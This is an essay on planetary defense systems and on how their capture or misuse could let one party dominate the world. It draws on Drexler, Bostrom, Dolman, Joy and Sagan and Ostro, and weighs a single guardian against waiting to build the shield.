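# Capture and Weaponization of Planetary Defense Systems

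## What a planetary defense system is and how it can be turned

A planetary defense system, or shield, is a standing system that watches for dangers anywhere on or near Earth and can stop them. The danger might be a ballistic missile, an engineered disease, an asteroid, or a replicator, a machine that can build copies of itself from common materials. The shield might be hardware, such as armed satellites, or an institution with inspectors and police, but nobody has yet built a complete one.

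A planetary defense system powerful enough to stop any attacker anywhere also gives whoever controls it enough power to dominate everyone else, whatever its builders intended.

Astronomers use "planetary defense" more narrowly. *Enabling planetary defense* (Kendal, Kujawa and Lubin, 2026) defines it as measures to prevent or soften collisions between the Earth and asteroids, comets or their fragments. The broader sense also covers dangers that people create, which raise harder questions because the system then has to monitor people.

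### Four steps: sense, classify, decide, neutralize

Michael Byers and Aaron Boley of the University of British Columbia list the tasks of asteroid defense as detection, characterisation, risk assessment and, if necessary, deflection. Any shield follows nearly the same sequence. Sensors pick something up, a person or an automated system classifies it as a threat or as harmless, someone decides what to do, and the shield neutralizes the threat by destroying, disabling, diverting or detaining it.

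The philosopher Nick Bostrom illustrates all four steps with a thought experiment called the "High-tech Panopticon" in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). In this scenario, everyone wears a tag around the neck with cameras and microphones that upload sound and video all day. Software interprets the recordings and sends any feeds that show suspicious activity to a monitoring station, where an officer watches, listens and chooses a response. The officer can question the wearer over an audio link or send an inspector, a police unit or a drone, and a wearer who refuses to stop may face arrest. Bostrom estimates that if the cost fell to about $140 per person per year, monitoring the whole world would take less than 1% of world GDP.

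Sometimes the same people carry out several of the steps. The Kinetic Energy Interceptor was a ground-based American missile defense project that ended in 2009. The National Research Council's *Making Sense of Ballistic Missile Defense* (2012) describes how overhead sensors would have reported a launch directly to a firing unit, whose control system would have evaluated and classified the threat and launched an interceptor. In expected combat, the unit's commander would already have had permission to fire, so most of the decision would have been made before any threat appeared.

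The nearest existing term for a shield is "existential safety system", from *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020). It means a somewhat autonomous unit of people, automated tools or both that exists mainly to protect global public safety against dangers on the scale of human extinction. The term is broader than "shield" because it includes systems that only warn human authorities. Most of the paper's examples are of this kind, such as a system that tracks where in the world people could easily build a destructive technology. Only one, which helps issue shutdown commands to dangerous automated systems, includes neutralization. A warning network can be used to spy on people or mislead them, but it cannot by itself destroy or detain anyone.

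### What makes a shield planetary

A national air defense system also senses, classifies, decides and neutralizes. Three further properties make a shield planetary.

One feature of such a system is that it covers everyone, including people whose governments never agreed to it. The usual reason is that a single gap can defeat the whole system. Bostrom imagines a biotechnology so potent that one malicious use could kill billions. In that case, a state that declined to monitor its citizens, even out of respect for their privacy, would leave every other country exposed. No country can opt out of a system built on this reasoning, so nobody would be outside it to oppose it if it went wrong.

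Another is standing authority, meaning permission to act without asking anyone at the time. Missile defense shows why designers want it. According to the National Research Council, a hostile missile's powered flight often ends as little as a minute after its launch is detected, and rarely more than 250 seconds after. A system meant to hit the missile in that time needs a commander on the spot who already has authorization from the national leadership.

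Asteroid defense today has no such authority. In December 2024, astronomers discovered the asteroid 2024 YR4, and early predictions gave it a 1.3% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The public saw what Kendal and colleagues call "the activation of a plan to make a plan", as two UN-endorsed groups began work, one on warning and one on planning possible missions. Neither group can enforce its recommendations.

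The last property is that there is little time for appeal. *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome* (Stein, Lewis and Lair, 2026) models space-based interceptors with 15, 30 or 45 seconds to detect a launch, assess it, decide and send the order. The 15-second case leaves "functionally no decision time". Other military space systems already work faster. According to The Space Review's *Decisions without deciders*, software makes a growing share of the decisions about who sees, who communicates and who moves in a contested environment, in milliseconds and under rules that people wrote months earlier.

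An interceptor can hit a rocket by mistake before the rocket's owner has time to object. When there is so little time, the people who wrote the rules for firing effectively decide what gets hit, so anyone who wants to control the defense system has reason to target them.

### Three routes to domination

Capture means gaining control of a planetary defense system to serve one party's ends, whether outsiders seize it, insiders take it over, or someone gradually steers it. The Foresight Institute's *Defend Against Physical Threats* gives a reason to expect attempts, since any position of power attracts competition. The greater the power, the harder people compete and the less likely it is that they all mean well. Putting honest officials in charge does not remove the problem, because they become targets for extortion and takeover.

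A hypothetical example makes it easier to distinguish the ways a planetary defense system can be turned. Suppose the world protects itself against homemade plagues. Sensors sample the air and sewage of every city, and software compares the samples with a list of dangerous organisms. A duty officer confirms each match. Teams stationed within an hour's flight then seal and sterilize the building the sample came from.

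A state or faction could seize the system. Suppose the general who commands the sterilizing teams and a dozen night-shift officers change the duty roster over a holiday weekend. By Monday they can seal any building in the world, and governments are afraid to meet indoors.

The lawful operator of a planetary defense system can weaponize its neutralizing power without anyone breaking in. Suppose the country that hosts the control center is losing a dispute with a neighbor over fishing rights. Its foreign minister mentions to the neighbor that the neighbor's main port has been giving odd readings lately, implying that the port could be quarantined. A month of quarantine would cost the neighbor far more than the fishing rights are worth, so it gives way before the host sends out a single team.

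Whoever defines threats can use that power to avoid being replaced. In one scenario, a board of scientists keeps the list of dangerous organisms. After a real attack on a sensor station, the board adds sabotage of the shield to the list of threats. It later adds planning sabotage, and then campaigning to cut the shield's budget, which it regards as help to saboteurs. When a group of legislatures moves to replace the board, the legislators count as threats under the board's definition.

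The general needed the power to decide and the foreign minister needed the power to neutralize, while the board needed only the power to classify. The board took control through steps that each looked defensible, and no one could have named the day of the coup. Lock-in means that no one can any longer remove or overrule those who control the shield or its definition of a threat. The general and the foreign minister may want lock-in too, since otherwise the next government could undo what they did.

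### Malfunction is a different problem

A defense system can also do terrible harm when nobody is trying to exploit it. In 1983 the Soviet early-warning system reported five incoming American missiles, and the officer Stanislav Petrov correctly dismissed the report as a false alarm. Seth Baum's *Accounting for Violent Conflict Risk in Planetary Defense Decisions*, from the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, describes a related danger in which a government mistakes an asteroid exploding in the atmosphere for a nuclear attack and launches a first strike, believing it is retaliating. Baum counts seven past events that could have started such a conflict, including a 2018 explosion above the Bering Sea that released 173 kilotons of energy. The 15-second interceptors that Stein and colleagues modelled might likewise fire at peaceful space launches.

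Engineers have an established way of thinking about such cases. The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", and *Not All Anquan Is the Same* (2026) proposes separate terms for the two. It explains that safety engineers begin by asking how failures, design defects or operating errors could bring a system into a hazardous state, not whether there is an attacker. Their remedies are hazard analysis, testing and verification.

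Those remedies do little against capture. The general in the example needs the sensors and the teams to work perfectly, so a more reliable system is more worth capturing. Speed makes both problems worse, because taking people out of the decision to save time removes the person who, like Petrov, might recognize a false alarm and the officer who might refuse an unlawful order.

### When a shield is worth having

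Baum's name for a choice of this kind is a risk-risk tradeoff, in which an action lowers one risk and may raise another. Baum (2019), in *Risk-Risk Tradeoff Analysis of Nuclear Explosives for Asteroid Deflection*, worked through one case, and the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's summary of that paper gives the test: the action is beneficial only if it decreases the one risk more than it increases the other. Applied to a shield, the test becomes an inequality. The shield is worth having if

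*e* × *p* × *H* > *c* × *M*

where *p* is the yearly probability of the catastrophe without a shield, *e* is the fraction of that risk the shield removes, *H* is the harm the catastrophe would do, *c* is the yearly probability that someone captures or misuses the shield, and *M* is the harm that would follow.

Suppose a catastrophe has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year and a shield removes 90% of that risk. Suppose also, for now, that capture would be exactly as bad as the catastrophe, so *H* and *M* cancel. If the yearly risk of capture is 0.5 in 1,000, the total risk with the shield is 0.6 in 1,000 (0.1 from the catastrophe plus 0.5 from capture), compared with 1 in 1,000 without it. If the capture risk exceeds the 0.9 in 1,000 that the shield removes, or about one capture every 1,100 years, the world is safer without the shield. Few human institutions have existed long enough to show they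 can meet that standard.

The threshold moves with the harm that capture would do:

| Harm of capture, compared with the catastrophe | Yearly capture risk above which the shield is worse than none |
|---|---|
| Half as bad | 1.8 in 1,000 |
| Equally bad | 0.9 in 1,000 |
| Ten times as bad | 0.09 in 1,000 |
| A hundred times as bad | 0.009 in 1,000 |

The lower rows matter mainly because capture could be permanent. Suppose the catastrophe and the capture do equal damage per year, but the world recovers from the catastrophe in 50 years while the captors rule for 500. Capture is then ten times as bad, and the shield's annual risk of capture must stay below about one in 11,000. If nobody can ever remove the captors, the total harm grows for as long as there are people to suffer it, and the acceptable risk falls toward zero.

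A small yearly risk of capture also accumulates if capture is permanent. At a risk of 0.5 in 1,000 a year, the world would spend about 0.5% of its time under a captured system if each capture lasted ten years. If the first capture were permanent, the chance of living under a captured system would be about 5% after a century and 39% after a thousand years.

Capture might last that long. Bostrom warns that if a harmful ideology or interest group captured a world government, it could be "game over for political progress", because the regime might never allow anyone to try an alternative. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) adds that a global government would have no competing states and that a regime could secure permanent loyalty from AI supporters far more easily than from human ones. Foreign rivals and wavering supporters have brought down many regimes, but a regime that had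 captured a planetary defense system might face neither.

Extinction is also permanent, so for a shield that guards against it, the comparison depends on which permanent outcome is worse. The argument from permanence is strongest against shields that guard against disasters the world could recover from.

The simple version needs three corrections. Bostrom points out that a careful surveillance project begun in calm times might preempt a more dangerous one that a government would otherwise rush through in a crisis. So *c* should count only the risk that the shield adds, which could be negative. Critch and Krueger note that people without a shield may also have to give up valuable activities that are too dangerous to pursue unprotected, and this loss should be added to the left-hand side. The third correction is to include malfunction on the right-hand side.

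The larger problem is that nobody knows the values in the inequality. In *Long-Range Consequences of Interplanetary Collisions* (1994), Sagan and Ostro made an early comparison for asteroid deflection, between an impact risk of one in a few thousand per century and a risk of misuse that they called unknown "but probably much higher". A quarter of a century later, Baum judged that nuclear deflection would tend to raise total risk, though he said he had low confidence in this. The inequality still helps locate disagreements, because people who disagree about shields disagree about how likely capture is, how long it would last, or how much a better design could reduce either.

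Design cannot make the power itself disappear. As *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) observes, any means of preventing humanity's destruction requires the power to prevent it to exist somewhere, in one place or in many. There are four main answers to the question of who should hold that power, and when:

- A single guardian: one state, coalition or body alone controls the shield.
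- Waiting: nobody builds the shield until a particular threat makes it necessary.
- Joint ownership: many states hold one shield in common under shared rules.
- Overlapping shields: several separately controlled shields cover the same ground and watch one another.

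## The case for a single guardian

Supporters of a single guardian argue that if a technology is dangerous enough, only one power should protect against it. They reason that a power able to stop every attacker must be stronger than all of them, and that two powers that strong might fight each other before they protected anyone.

### The leading force and its shield

In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the American engineer K. Eric Drexler applied this reasoning to machines too small to see. He expected people to learn to build almost anything atom by atom, using molecular devices he called assemblers. Some assemblers, called replicators, would be able to copy themselves. A replicator that escaped, or that someone built as a weapon, could destroy life on a large scale.

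His argument begins with the claim that a dangerous replicator would be much easier to design than a system for fighting it, just as a bacterium is far simpler than an immune system. The danger would therefore probably arrive before the defense, and people would need to hold it off in the meantime.

Drexler worried least about accidents. Designers could give each replicator a counter that stopped it after a fixed number of copies, or make it depend on a synthetic "vitamin" that exists only in the laboratory. Theft would be harder to prevent because thieves are intelligent, so he wanted to give people less reason to steal. Everyone could own "limited assemblers", which would make only the products their designers had programmed, such as houses, cars and toothbrushes. Researchers and hobbyists could experiment in sealed laboratories the size of a thumb, with a working space no wider than a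 human hair. Any attempt to break in would set off a charge that would melt the contents. The developers could also destroy their records of building the first assemblers.

All of this would only buy time, because people who wanted power would keep trying to build unrestricted assemblers and would eventually succeed. Drexler thought only "detailed, universal policing on a totalitarian scale" could stop them indefinitely. He warned that if anything like a modern government did the policing, the cure would be "roughly as dangerous as the disease". He also doubted people would stay perfectly vigilant forever.

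The defense therefore has to work after hostile replicators are loose. A fixed wall can keep out small replicators but not a large, organized attack. Drexler instead proposed an "active shield", an automated defense that seeks out and fights dangerous replicators, much like white blood cells fighting germs.

He admitted it would be hard to predict who would win an open-ended arms race between powers with replicators, so his plan depends on that race never happening. The first state or alliance to develop assemblers, which he called the leading force, would gain a temporary but overwhelming military advantage. If it was unsure of winning a later arms race, it would probably use that advantage to stop its opponents from catching up. Like a police force, the shield would then have to deal only with what attackers could gather in secret inside the territory it already protected, rather than with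 an attack backed by the resources of half a continent.

The leading force would also have a head start in design. If automated engineering systems worked a million times faster than people, they could do a million years of ordinary engineering in one year. Engineers and hobbyists would invent threats and shields and test them against each other in the sealed laboratories. The most promising shields would then go to trials in Earthlike environments in space.

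Drexler had no design for a shield in 1986, but he argued by analogy that one was possible. Living things have defended themselves against molecular replicators for a billion years, and defenders of every kind fight on home ground, with prepared positions, stockpiles and allies. He conceded that such defenses often fail. An immune system can fail in millions of animals without ending the species, but a planetary shield might get only one chance.

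### How to restrain the leading force

Drexler's next chapter, on the politics, rejected most of the obvious strategies. If the democracies banned research at home, a more repressive state would take the lead. A worldwide ban would fail because no clear line separates ordinary biochemistry from nanotechnology and because inspectors could not find microscopic machines. Suppressing the research by force would require one power to conquer and occupy nuclear-armed states, and that power would then have shown that it was willing to use its strength. A secret race might provoke the Soviet Union to attack while it still could. A balance of power had kept some measure of peace for four decades, but with replicators, falling one day behind could be fatal. Even if both sides developed the technology together and were equal in power, each would be safer if it struck first, like two gunmen with drawn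 weapons.

That left the democracies, which he counted together as the leading force, to keep their lead while frightening others as little as possible. He wanted the institutions in charge of the shield to have checks and balances and to work as openly as their mission allowed. Their aims should be so hard to change that even opponents could trust them to stay the same. The democracies might also invite the Soviets to take part, since even a rejected offer would give some reassurance. But he thought they could probably manage without Soviet help if they were strong and did not threaten any government's control over its own territory.

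It is hard to see how they could keep that promise and also stop rivals from catching up. Drexler himself says that checking what another country's laboratories are doing would take constant, intimate inspection. A government that had to let foreign inspectors into its laboratories, and stop work when they told it to, would already have lost some control over its territory.

His most specific safeguard was to put the shield outside anyone's control. He imagined an orbiting missile defense that would fire only at massive flights of missiles and could not tell one side's missiles from the other's, so it would protect both. No general would command it from day to day, and other countries could inspect its key designs, components and production steps.

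The idea works better against missiles than against replicators. Engineers can describe a launch of a thousand missiles in advance, and nothing harmless looks like one. An active shield has to handle every threat an intelligent enemy might invent, so somebody has to keep updating its definition of a threat. Whoever does that is in the same position as the board of scientists that kept the list of dangerous organisms.

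Drexler accepted the risk partly because he saw no way to stop the technology and knew of no plausible alternative to active shields. He was also reassured by experience with democratic governments, which can already devastate continents and imprison or kill their own citizens. People live with this, he argued, because those governments are "fairly tame and stable". He thought that democracies suffered more from sloth and incompetence than from evil, and that redundancy could make institutions reliable even when their members were not.

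However, those governments are tame partly because they need their citizens as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. In a later chapter, Drexler feared that totalitarian states with technology "needing neither workers nor soldiers" might discard most of their people. A democracy with the same technology would not need its citizens for those roles either, so it would lose one of its restraints just as it became the leading force.

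Critics objected more to the shield than to the politics. The computer scientist Bill Joy warned that it might attack the living world it was supposed to protect. A contributor to Nanotechnology Now (2004) called the concept "seemingly suicidal" and proposed the "superswarm option" instead, while admitting that it too was "in its own way, insane". The writer had long been troubled by having no better proposal, which is close to Drexler's own reason for keeping the shield.

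### The vulnerable world

Replicators are one example of a more general danger. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from a giant urn without being able to put them back, since people cannot uninvent things. White balls are beneficial, gray ones are moderately harmful or mixed, and a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Nobody has drawn a black ball yet, which he attributes to luck. He described the High-tech Panopticon to show what protection against this danger might involve.

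To show what a black ball might be like, he imagines that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. Governments could not collect all the world's glass and metal, and they could not keep the secret for long because other physicists would rediscover it. In reality, a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to produce.

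Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological development will eventually make the devastation of civilization extremely likely unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from breaking the law, and no world body can reliably make states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake. People's motives also vary so widely that a few, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilization even if they suffered badly for it. Devastation means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's people or a drop in world GDP of more than 50% lasting over a decade. Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

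He sorts the dangers by how they come about:

- Type 1: a technology makes mass destruction so easy that individuals or small groups can carry it out, as with the glass-and-battery bomb.
- Type 2a: a few powerful actors, usually states, have an incentive to do enormous harm, for example because whoever launches nuclear weapons first escapes retaliation.
- Type 2b: very many people each gain from doing a little harm, and the total is devastating, as in a much worse version of global warming.
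- Type 0: a technology carries a hidden risk, and people who mean well and cooperate fully set off a disaster by accident.

Less drastic remedies leave much of this danger in place. Bostrom thinks stopping all technological development would itself be a catastrophe. Developing protective technologies first gains time, but does not solve the problem permanently if destruction remains easier than protection. Changing people's motives does little to reduce the Type 1 risk. He suggests that halving the apocalyptic residual might cut that risk by only 5% or 10%. Nobody knows whether it would take one such person or thousands to bring civilization down, and halving their number helps only if the number required lies between the old total and the new one. If the uncertainty spans four orders of magnitude, the chance of that is about 8%.

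The remedy for Type 1 is preventive policing that almost nobody can evade. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the residual. Among 8 billion people, one in a million is 8,000 would-be attackers. If each tries once to destroy a city and the police stop 99% of them, the world still loses 80 cities. The remedy for Type 2 is global governance that can overrule states. A world body could ban nuclear weapons and send inspectors, or keep an arsenal in case anyone cheated. Neither remedy does much about Type 0, where even a well-coordinated world would have gone ahead with the technology.

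This argument supports certain powers, and a single guardian is only one way to obtain them. Bostrom writes that, as far as the hypothesis goes, one superpower could in theory be enough if it became so dominant that it could impose a solution on everyone else in a dire emergency. He does not recommend this. He gives a reason for stronger policing and governance but leaves open whether it outweighs the reasons against them.

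He grants that those reasons are serious. Better means of social control could protect despots from rebellion, and an intolerant majority could use surveillance to force its views on everybody. Building the system but leaving it switched off would still create "turnkey totalitarianism", because anyone who gained control of it could turn it on. He also considers rulers who, with robot workers and an AI police force, might kill much of their own population to keep power or gain resources. He thinks such rulers would often have less reason to kill, because they would be secure and rich. But he classes the case as a form of Type 2a, so under his own scheme a guardian could become one of the dangers it was created to prevent.

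Safeguards might help, such as requiring several independent parties to give permission before the system operates and showing each official only the information their job requires. In one variation, software would send an anonymized recording of suspicious behavior to 100 randomly chosen citizens, and the authorities would receive it only if at least ten of them thought it needed investigation. Bostrom leaves open how likely such designs are to work in practice.

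He might accept the remaining risk because the alternative could be worse and arrive with little warning. A reliable surveillance system would take many years to build, but a dangerous discovery might first be used within days or hours. He thinks a general ability to stop Type 1 attacks might be worth having even if the system made tyranny more likely overall.

The economist Robin Hanson questioned the evidence in a reply also titled *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. Many people in technology were warning that small groups could do more and more damage with guns, germs, computer hacking and other means, but Hanson had yet to see a data series showing such a trend for any of them. He also worried that reasoning from very unlikely, extreme cases would lead to bad policy.

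The lack of a trend does not refute the hypothesis, since a single black ball could be drawn without one. But the lack of a trend does affect how much protection is justified, because Bostrom says the strength of his argument is roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true. Hanson and his fellow economist Bryan Caplan also object to giving a single authority power over the whole world.

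### Policing the world from orbit

In *Astropolitik* (2002), Everett Dolman, a strategist who has taught at the US Air Force's School of Advanced Air and Space Studies, urged the United States to act as guardian by seizing military control of low Earth orbit and policing it for everybody. Havercroft and Duvall's *Critical astropolitics* quotes his reasoning that control of low Earth orbit leads to control of near-Earth space, then to domination of the Earth, and that "Who dominates Terra determines the destiny of humankind."

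Under Dolman's plan, the United States would first withdraw from the existing space treaties and announce free-market rules for claiming territory in space. It would then put lasers or other weapons into low Earth orbit, where they could destroy any military satellite another state tried to launch, as well as ground sites that threatened American satellites. Commercial spacecraft could still fly, but only if their owners gave advance notice of their mission and flight plan. Dolman calls this, in effect, "a police blockade of all current spaceports". Finally, a new national agency would coordinate American space projects and run propaganda to keep the public enthusiastic.

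Dolman claims that everyone would benefit from American control of space. An orbiting missile defense could shoot down a missile no matter who launched it, so the United States could interrupt a nuclear exchange between India and Pakistan without taking sides. Ground-based defenses protect only the area around them, and sending them to Israel or Taiwan would look like favoritism. He also expects American control to prevent an arms race in space, because no state would spend money challenging an opponent that already had the advantage of controlling orbit.

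He thinks weapons in space are inevitable, and that if one state must dominate there, it should be a liberal democracy whose government answers to its people. He calls the United States the most benign state ever to attempt hegemony over most of the world. He does not claim that it has a right to dominate space, and argues that in this case might does make right. But in *Foundations*, the book's second chapter, he says he chose the word "Astropolitik" for its negative connotations, and that the dominance it stands for is not necessary, inevitable or desirable.

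Sixteen years earlier, Drexler had named the same power as one reason orbital defenses frighten people. He wrote that almost any system that can destroy attacking missiles could also enforce a space blockade and stop an opponent from building its own defenses. Drexler wanted his automated shield to be incapable of the blockade that Dolman presents as ordinary police work.

In 2012, Dolman restated the plan as an answer to the rise of China and predicted that other states would grudgingly come to accept it. In *Astroimpolitic* (2013), Matthew Burris, a US Air Force lawyer, argued that those states would have strong reason to act while the United States was still testing and launching its weapons. Dolman meant to pay for the system by cutting conventional forces, so the United States would be weaker during those years. Even the finished system would be a single point of failure, since a rival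 that learned to disable the satellites would have little else to fear.

Burris also doubted that others would see the guardian as benign. A country that polices space can also choose which companies profit from it, so rivals would suspect greed even if the motive were security. Dolman had argued that orbital weapons pose little threat to a state's sovereignty because they can punish the state but cannot occupy it. Burris replied that a missile from orbit violates sovereignty just as a cruise missile from a ship does. He added that the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 guarantees all states free access to space and forbids any state to appropriate it. He considered these rules customary law, which binds even a state that leaves the treaty. In his view, a state may lawfully place conventional weapons in orbit but may not use them to keep other states out of space.

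Later events support Burris's view of how rivals respond. Dolman expected control of orbit to discourage competitors, just as GPS, the American satellite navigation system, had discouraged rival systems. Russia has since restored its own network, and Europe and China have built theirs, even though the United States provides GPS signals for free. An armed blockade would give them a far stronger motive to compete.

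### Whether the first guardian stays benign

All three arguments work only if the first controller is benign and stays that way. The nearest thing to a test is the period from 1945 to 1949, when only the United States had nuclear weapons. Dolman points out that the United States did not use this advantage to attack the Soviet Union. This is some evidence of restraint, but the United States began the period by destroying two Japanese cities, and its monopoly ended with the first Soviet test.

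The same history counts against Drexler's prediction that a leading force would keep its rivals from catching up, because the United States did not stop the Soviet Union from doing so. A power restrained enough to be a safe guardian may be too restrained to secure the monopoly its shield depends on, and willingness to secure it by force would give others reason to fear the guardian. Bostrom's idea of requiring several independent parties to agree would ease that fear, but each added veto would slow the guardian down and divide control of it further.

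Guaranteeing that a guardian will stay benign is harder still. Dolman argues about which state to trust, but a democracy that holds an election every four years would choose a leader 25 times in a century. If each winner had a 1% chance of being willing to abuse the shield, there would be a 22% chance of at least one such leader. Courts and legislatures might stop that leader, unless the shield had made them powerless. The great inertia that Drexler wanted in the guardian's institutions would help while their aims were good, but it would protect the captors after a capture.

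Control can also change hands without an election. Bostrom notes that at one point during the August 1991 coup against Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev, the plotters held all three of the country's nuclear briefcases. The coup collapsed within days. If the plotters had stayed in power, they would still have faced the American arsenal, but a group that seized a single guardian's planetary defense system would face no comparable rival.

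## The case for not building the shield until it is needed

Nobody can capture a planetary defense system that does not exist. Some people who fear such systems therefore argue against building them. Bill Joy wanted the world to give up the technologies that would make one necessary. The astronomers Sagan and Ostro wanted to wait to build one until someone found an asteroid that was going to hit the Earth.

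### Relinquishment

Bill Joy was co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems when *Wired* published his essay "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" in April 2000. He worried about genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics because each might produce things that copy themselves. An engineered virus or a replicator, unlike a bomb, could keep spreading after a single release. Joy told Casey Walker, in *An Interview with Bill Joy* (2000), that work in these fields was moving from the laboratory to the computer, and that the barrier to making dangerous things would eventually disappear. He was less concerned about a James Bond villain than about an ordinary business venture causing a disaster that nobody had foreseen.

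Joy had two reasons for not relying on Drexler's active shield. First, he thought it would have to be perfect. Stopping one virus does not stop the next, so the defenders would need an immune system that could handle unknown threats as well as known ones, which he considered impossible. Second, he feared that the shield would attack the life it was meant to protect. Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, quote a later remark in which Joy called such a defense "so outlandishly dangerous" that he could not imagine anyone trying to deploy it.

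The remaining option was relinquishment, Joy's term for limiting the development of technologies that are too dangerous "by limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge" (quoted in Hughes, 2007, *Global Technology Regulation and Potentially Apocalyptic Technological Threats*). If this worked, the threat and the shield would both disappear, and the world would not have to trust anyone with either.

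Relinquishment works only if everybody complies, since a government that carried on in secret would face no defenses. Hughes points out that after the United States signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972, the Soviet Union and several other signatories secretly expanded their bioweapons programs. Catching such cheating would take the intimate inspection of laboratories that Drexler described, backed by the power to shut them down. But inspectors who can detect and neutralize threats worldwide are themselves a shield that somebody could capture. Hughes prefers global regulation to relinquishment, but his plan also needs agencies that can enforce their rules, and he concedes that the United Nations has often failed to make states cooperate.

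In *Promise + Peril* (2000), the inventor Ray Kurzweil shared Joy's fears and said he had helped bring the dangers to Joy's attention, but he rejected giving up whole fields of research. He argued that many separate projects are heading toward nanotechnology because they are making things smaller, so there is no single program to stop. A broad ban would drive the work underground, where terrorists and other irresponsible people would have a monopoly on the expertise. It would also deprive cancer patients of treatments they might otherwise get.

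Kurzweil proposed "fine-grained" relinquishment, in which engineers would give up only machines that can replicate in a natural environment or that carry their own replication instructions. In a design called the broadcast architecture, each machine would have to get those instructions from a secure central server. This would make accidents less likely, but whoever seized the server could control the replication of every machine that depended on it. Kurzweil (2006) later acknowledged that a determined person could get around the design.

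He also answered Joy's objection to the shield, saying that autoimmune diseases are no reason to do without an immune system, because nobody would live long without one. The comparison is weaker than it looks. When an autoimmune disease kills one person, everyone else survives, but there is only one biosphere. An immune system also has no commander, so nobody can take it over and turn it on their neighbors.

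Kurzweil's evidence from computers has a similar weakness. In 2000 he estimated that the harm from computer viruses was less than a tenth of 1% of the benefit from computers and networks, thanks to the defenses that had evolved against viruses. Those defenses improved because people could study each outbreak after it happened. He recognized that computer viruses rarely kill anyone, and argued that people would respond far more intensely to something that did. But a more intense response would help only if the first outbreak left people enough time to respond.

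Freitas and Merkle thought relinquishment would make the world more dangerous, because attempts to block the research would fail and would mostly slow down the responsible groups who might have built defenses. In late 2003, Joy said that since the technologies "won't stop themselves", people should do whatever they can to "give the good guys a head start", which Freitas and Merkle present as a concession. This remark brings Joy closer to Drexler's plan for a leading force, although someone can want the good guys to be ahead without wanting them to build a shield.

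### From runaway accidents to deliberate weapons

Drexler had always worried more about thieves than about accidents, but public debate focused on "gray goo", the idea that escaped replicators might turn the living world into copies of themselves. In 2004, he and Chris Phoenix, a fellow nanotechnology researcher, tried to move the debate past this idea with their paper "Safe Exponential Manufacturing".

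In the passages that Freitas and Merkle quote, the paper explains that early proposals relied on small self-replicating machines, but manufacturing does not need them. A nanofactory could use tiny machines that cannot move about, live off natural resources or mutate. Someone could still build a free-living replicator, but doing so would be very difficult and they would have little reason to try. Phoenix and Drexler thought military competition was the greater danger, because other weapons would be easier to build and more likely to attract funding. They still wanted to prohibit anything resembling a dangerous replicator.

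The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, which Freitas and Merkle also quote, explains why an accident is so unlikely. A replicator outside the factory would need to move around, protect itself from its surroundings, carry a complete set of blueprints, break down whatever chemicals it found and build copies from them. Nobody would combine all five abilities by mistake, though someone might do it deliberately, for example to blackmail a government.

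If accidents are unlikely, there is less reason to keep a shield running in case of one. But an attacker, unlike an accident, can choose a moment when no shield exists. Whether it is safe to wait until an attack to build the shield depends on how fast the attack would spread.

Freitas (2000), in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy*, argued that physics limits how fast replicators can spread, because they need energy and the right chemical elements, can travel only so fast, and give off heat as they work. According to Hughes, Freitas estimated that they could eat all the Earth's living matter in about a week. That is far too little time to invent a defense from nothing, but Hughes reports that Freitas thought they would more likely starve, burn themselves up or grow slowly enough for people to respond.

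Freitas therefore suggested a partial form of waiting, described by Kurzweil, in which only detectors and factories would be built in advance. The detectors would run all the time. When they found hostile replicators, engineers would quickly design a machine to destroy them and the factories would mass-produce it. Kurzweil thinks this would work at first but fail as hostile replicators became more intelligent, and that the world would eventually need a defense that can replicate too. An attacker might also spread dormant replicators around the world and activate them all at once, leaving no time to design a defense.

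In *The Superswarm Option*, the novelist John Robert Marlow (2004) proposed a swarm of defensive machines that would have to be in the air, the oceans and the ground before any attack began, because reinforcements could not arrive in time. He gave it no command center so that nobody could seize one, but he admitted that if the swarm as a whole went wrong, "there will be no stopping it". When a danger gives less warning, more of the shield has to exist in advance, which leaves more to capture.

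### The deflection dilemma

Asteroids usually give much more warning. Sagan and Ostro estimated that an asteroid would have to be roughly 1.5 kilometers wide to cause a global catastrophe. Its impact would release the energy of 100,000 megatons of TNT, end agriculture and probably kill more than a billion people. Impacts that disrupt civilization happen once every few hundred thousand years on average, so the odds of such an impact in the next century are one in a few thousand. If an impact killed 1.5 billion people every 500,000 years, the average would be 3,000 deaths a year. Smoking was killing about 3 million people a year at the time. Sagan and Ostro recognized that the end of civilization might be a different kind of harm from deaths spread over many years, but argued that other unlikely disasters, such as new pandemics, would then deserve the same attention.

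Opponents of building the shield early still supported searching for asteroids. A proposed survey called Spaceguard would have used six telescopes to find more than 95% of asteroids at least a kilometer wide within 30 years, for $300 million. If one was going to hit the Earth, astronomers would probably know many decades or even centuries ahead. Engineers could then build a defense with the technology of that time, which would probably be cheaper and safer. Waiting would therefore add almost no risk.

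Building the defense early could be very dangerous. The most widely discussed plan was to set off nuclear explosives just above the asteroid's surface when it was near the Sun. A single push that changed its speed by more than about one meter per second would break it apart, so the operators would move it with a series of explosions of up to 20 megatons each, checking its orbit after every one. The same technique could steer a harmless asteroid into the Earth. Sagan and Ostro accepted that this would be harder, but not by orders of magnitude.

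Their example was the asteroid 1991 OA, which is due to come close to the Earth's orbit in 2070. They and two colleagues calculated that explosions totaling only about 60 megatons, as much as three of the largest explosions in the herding plan, could make it hit the Earth. They knew of no other way for a small number of nuclear weapons to destroy global civilization.

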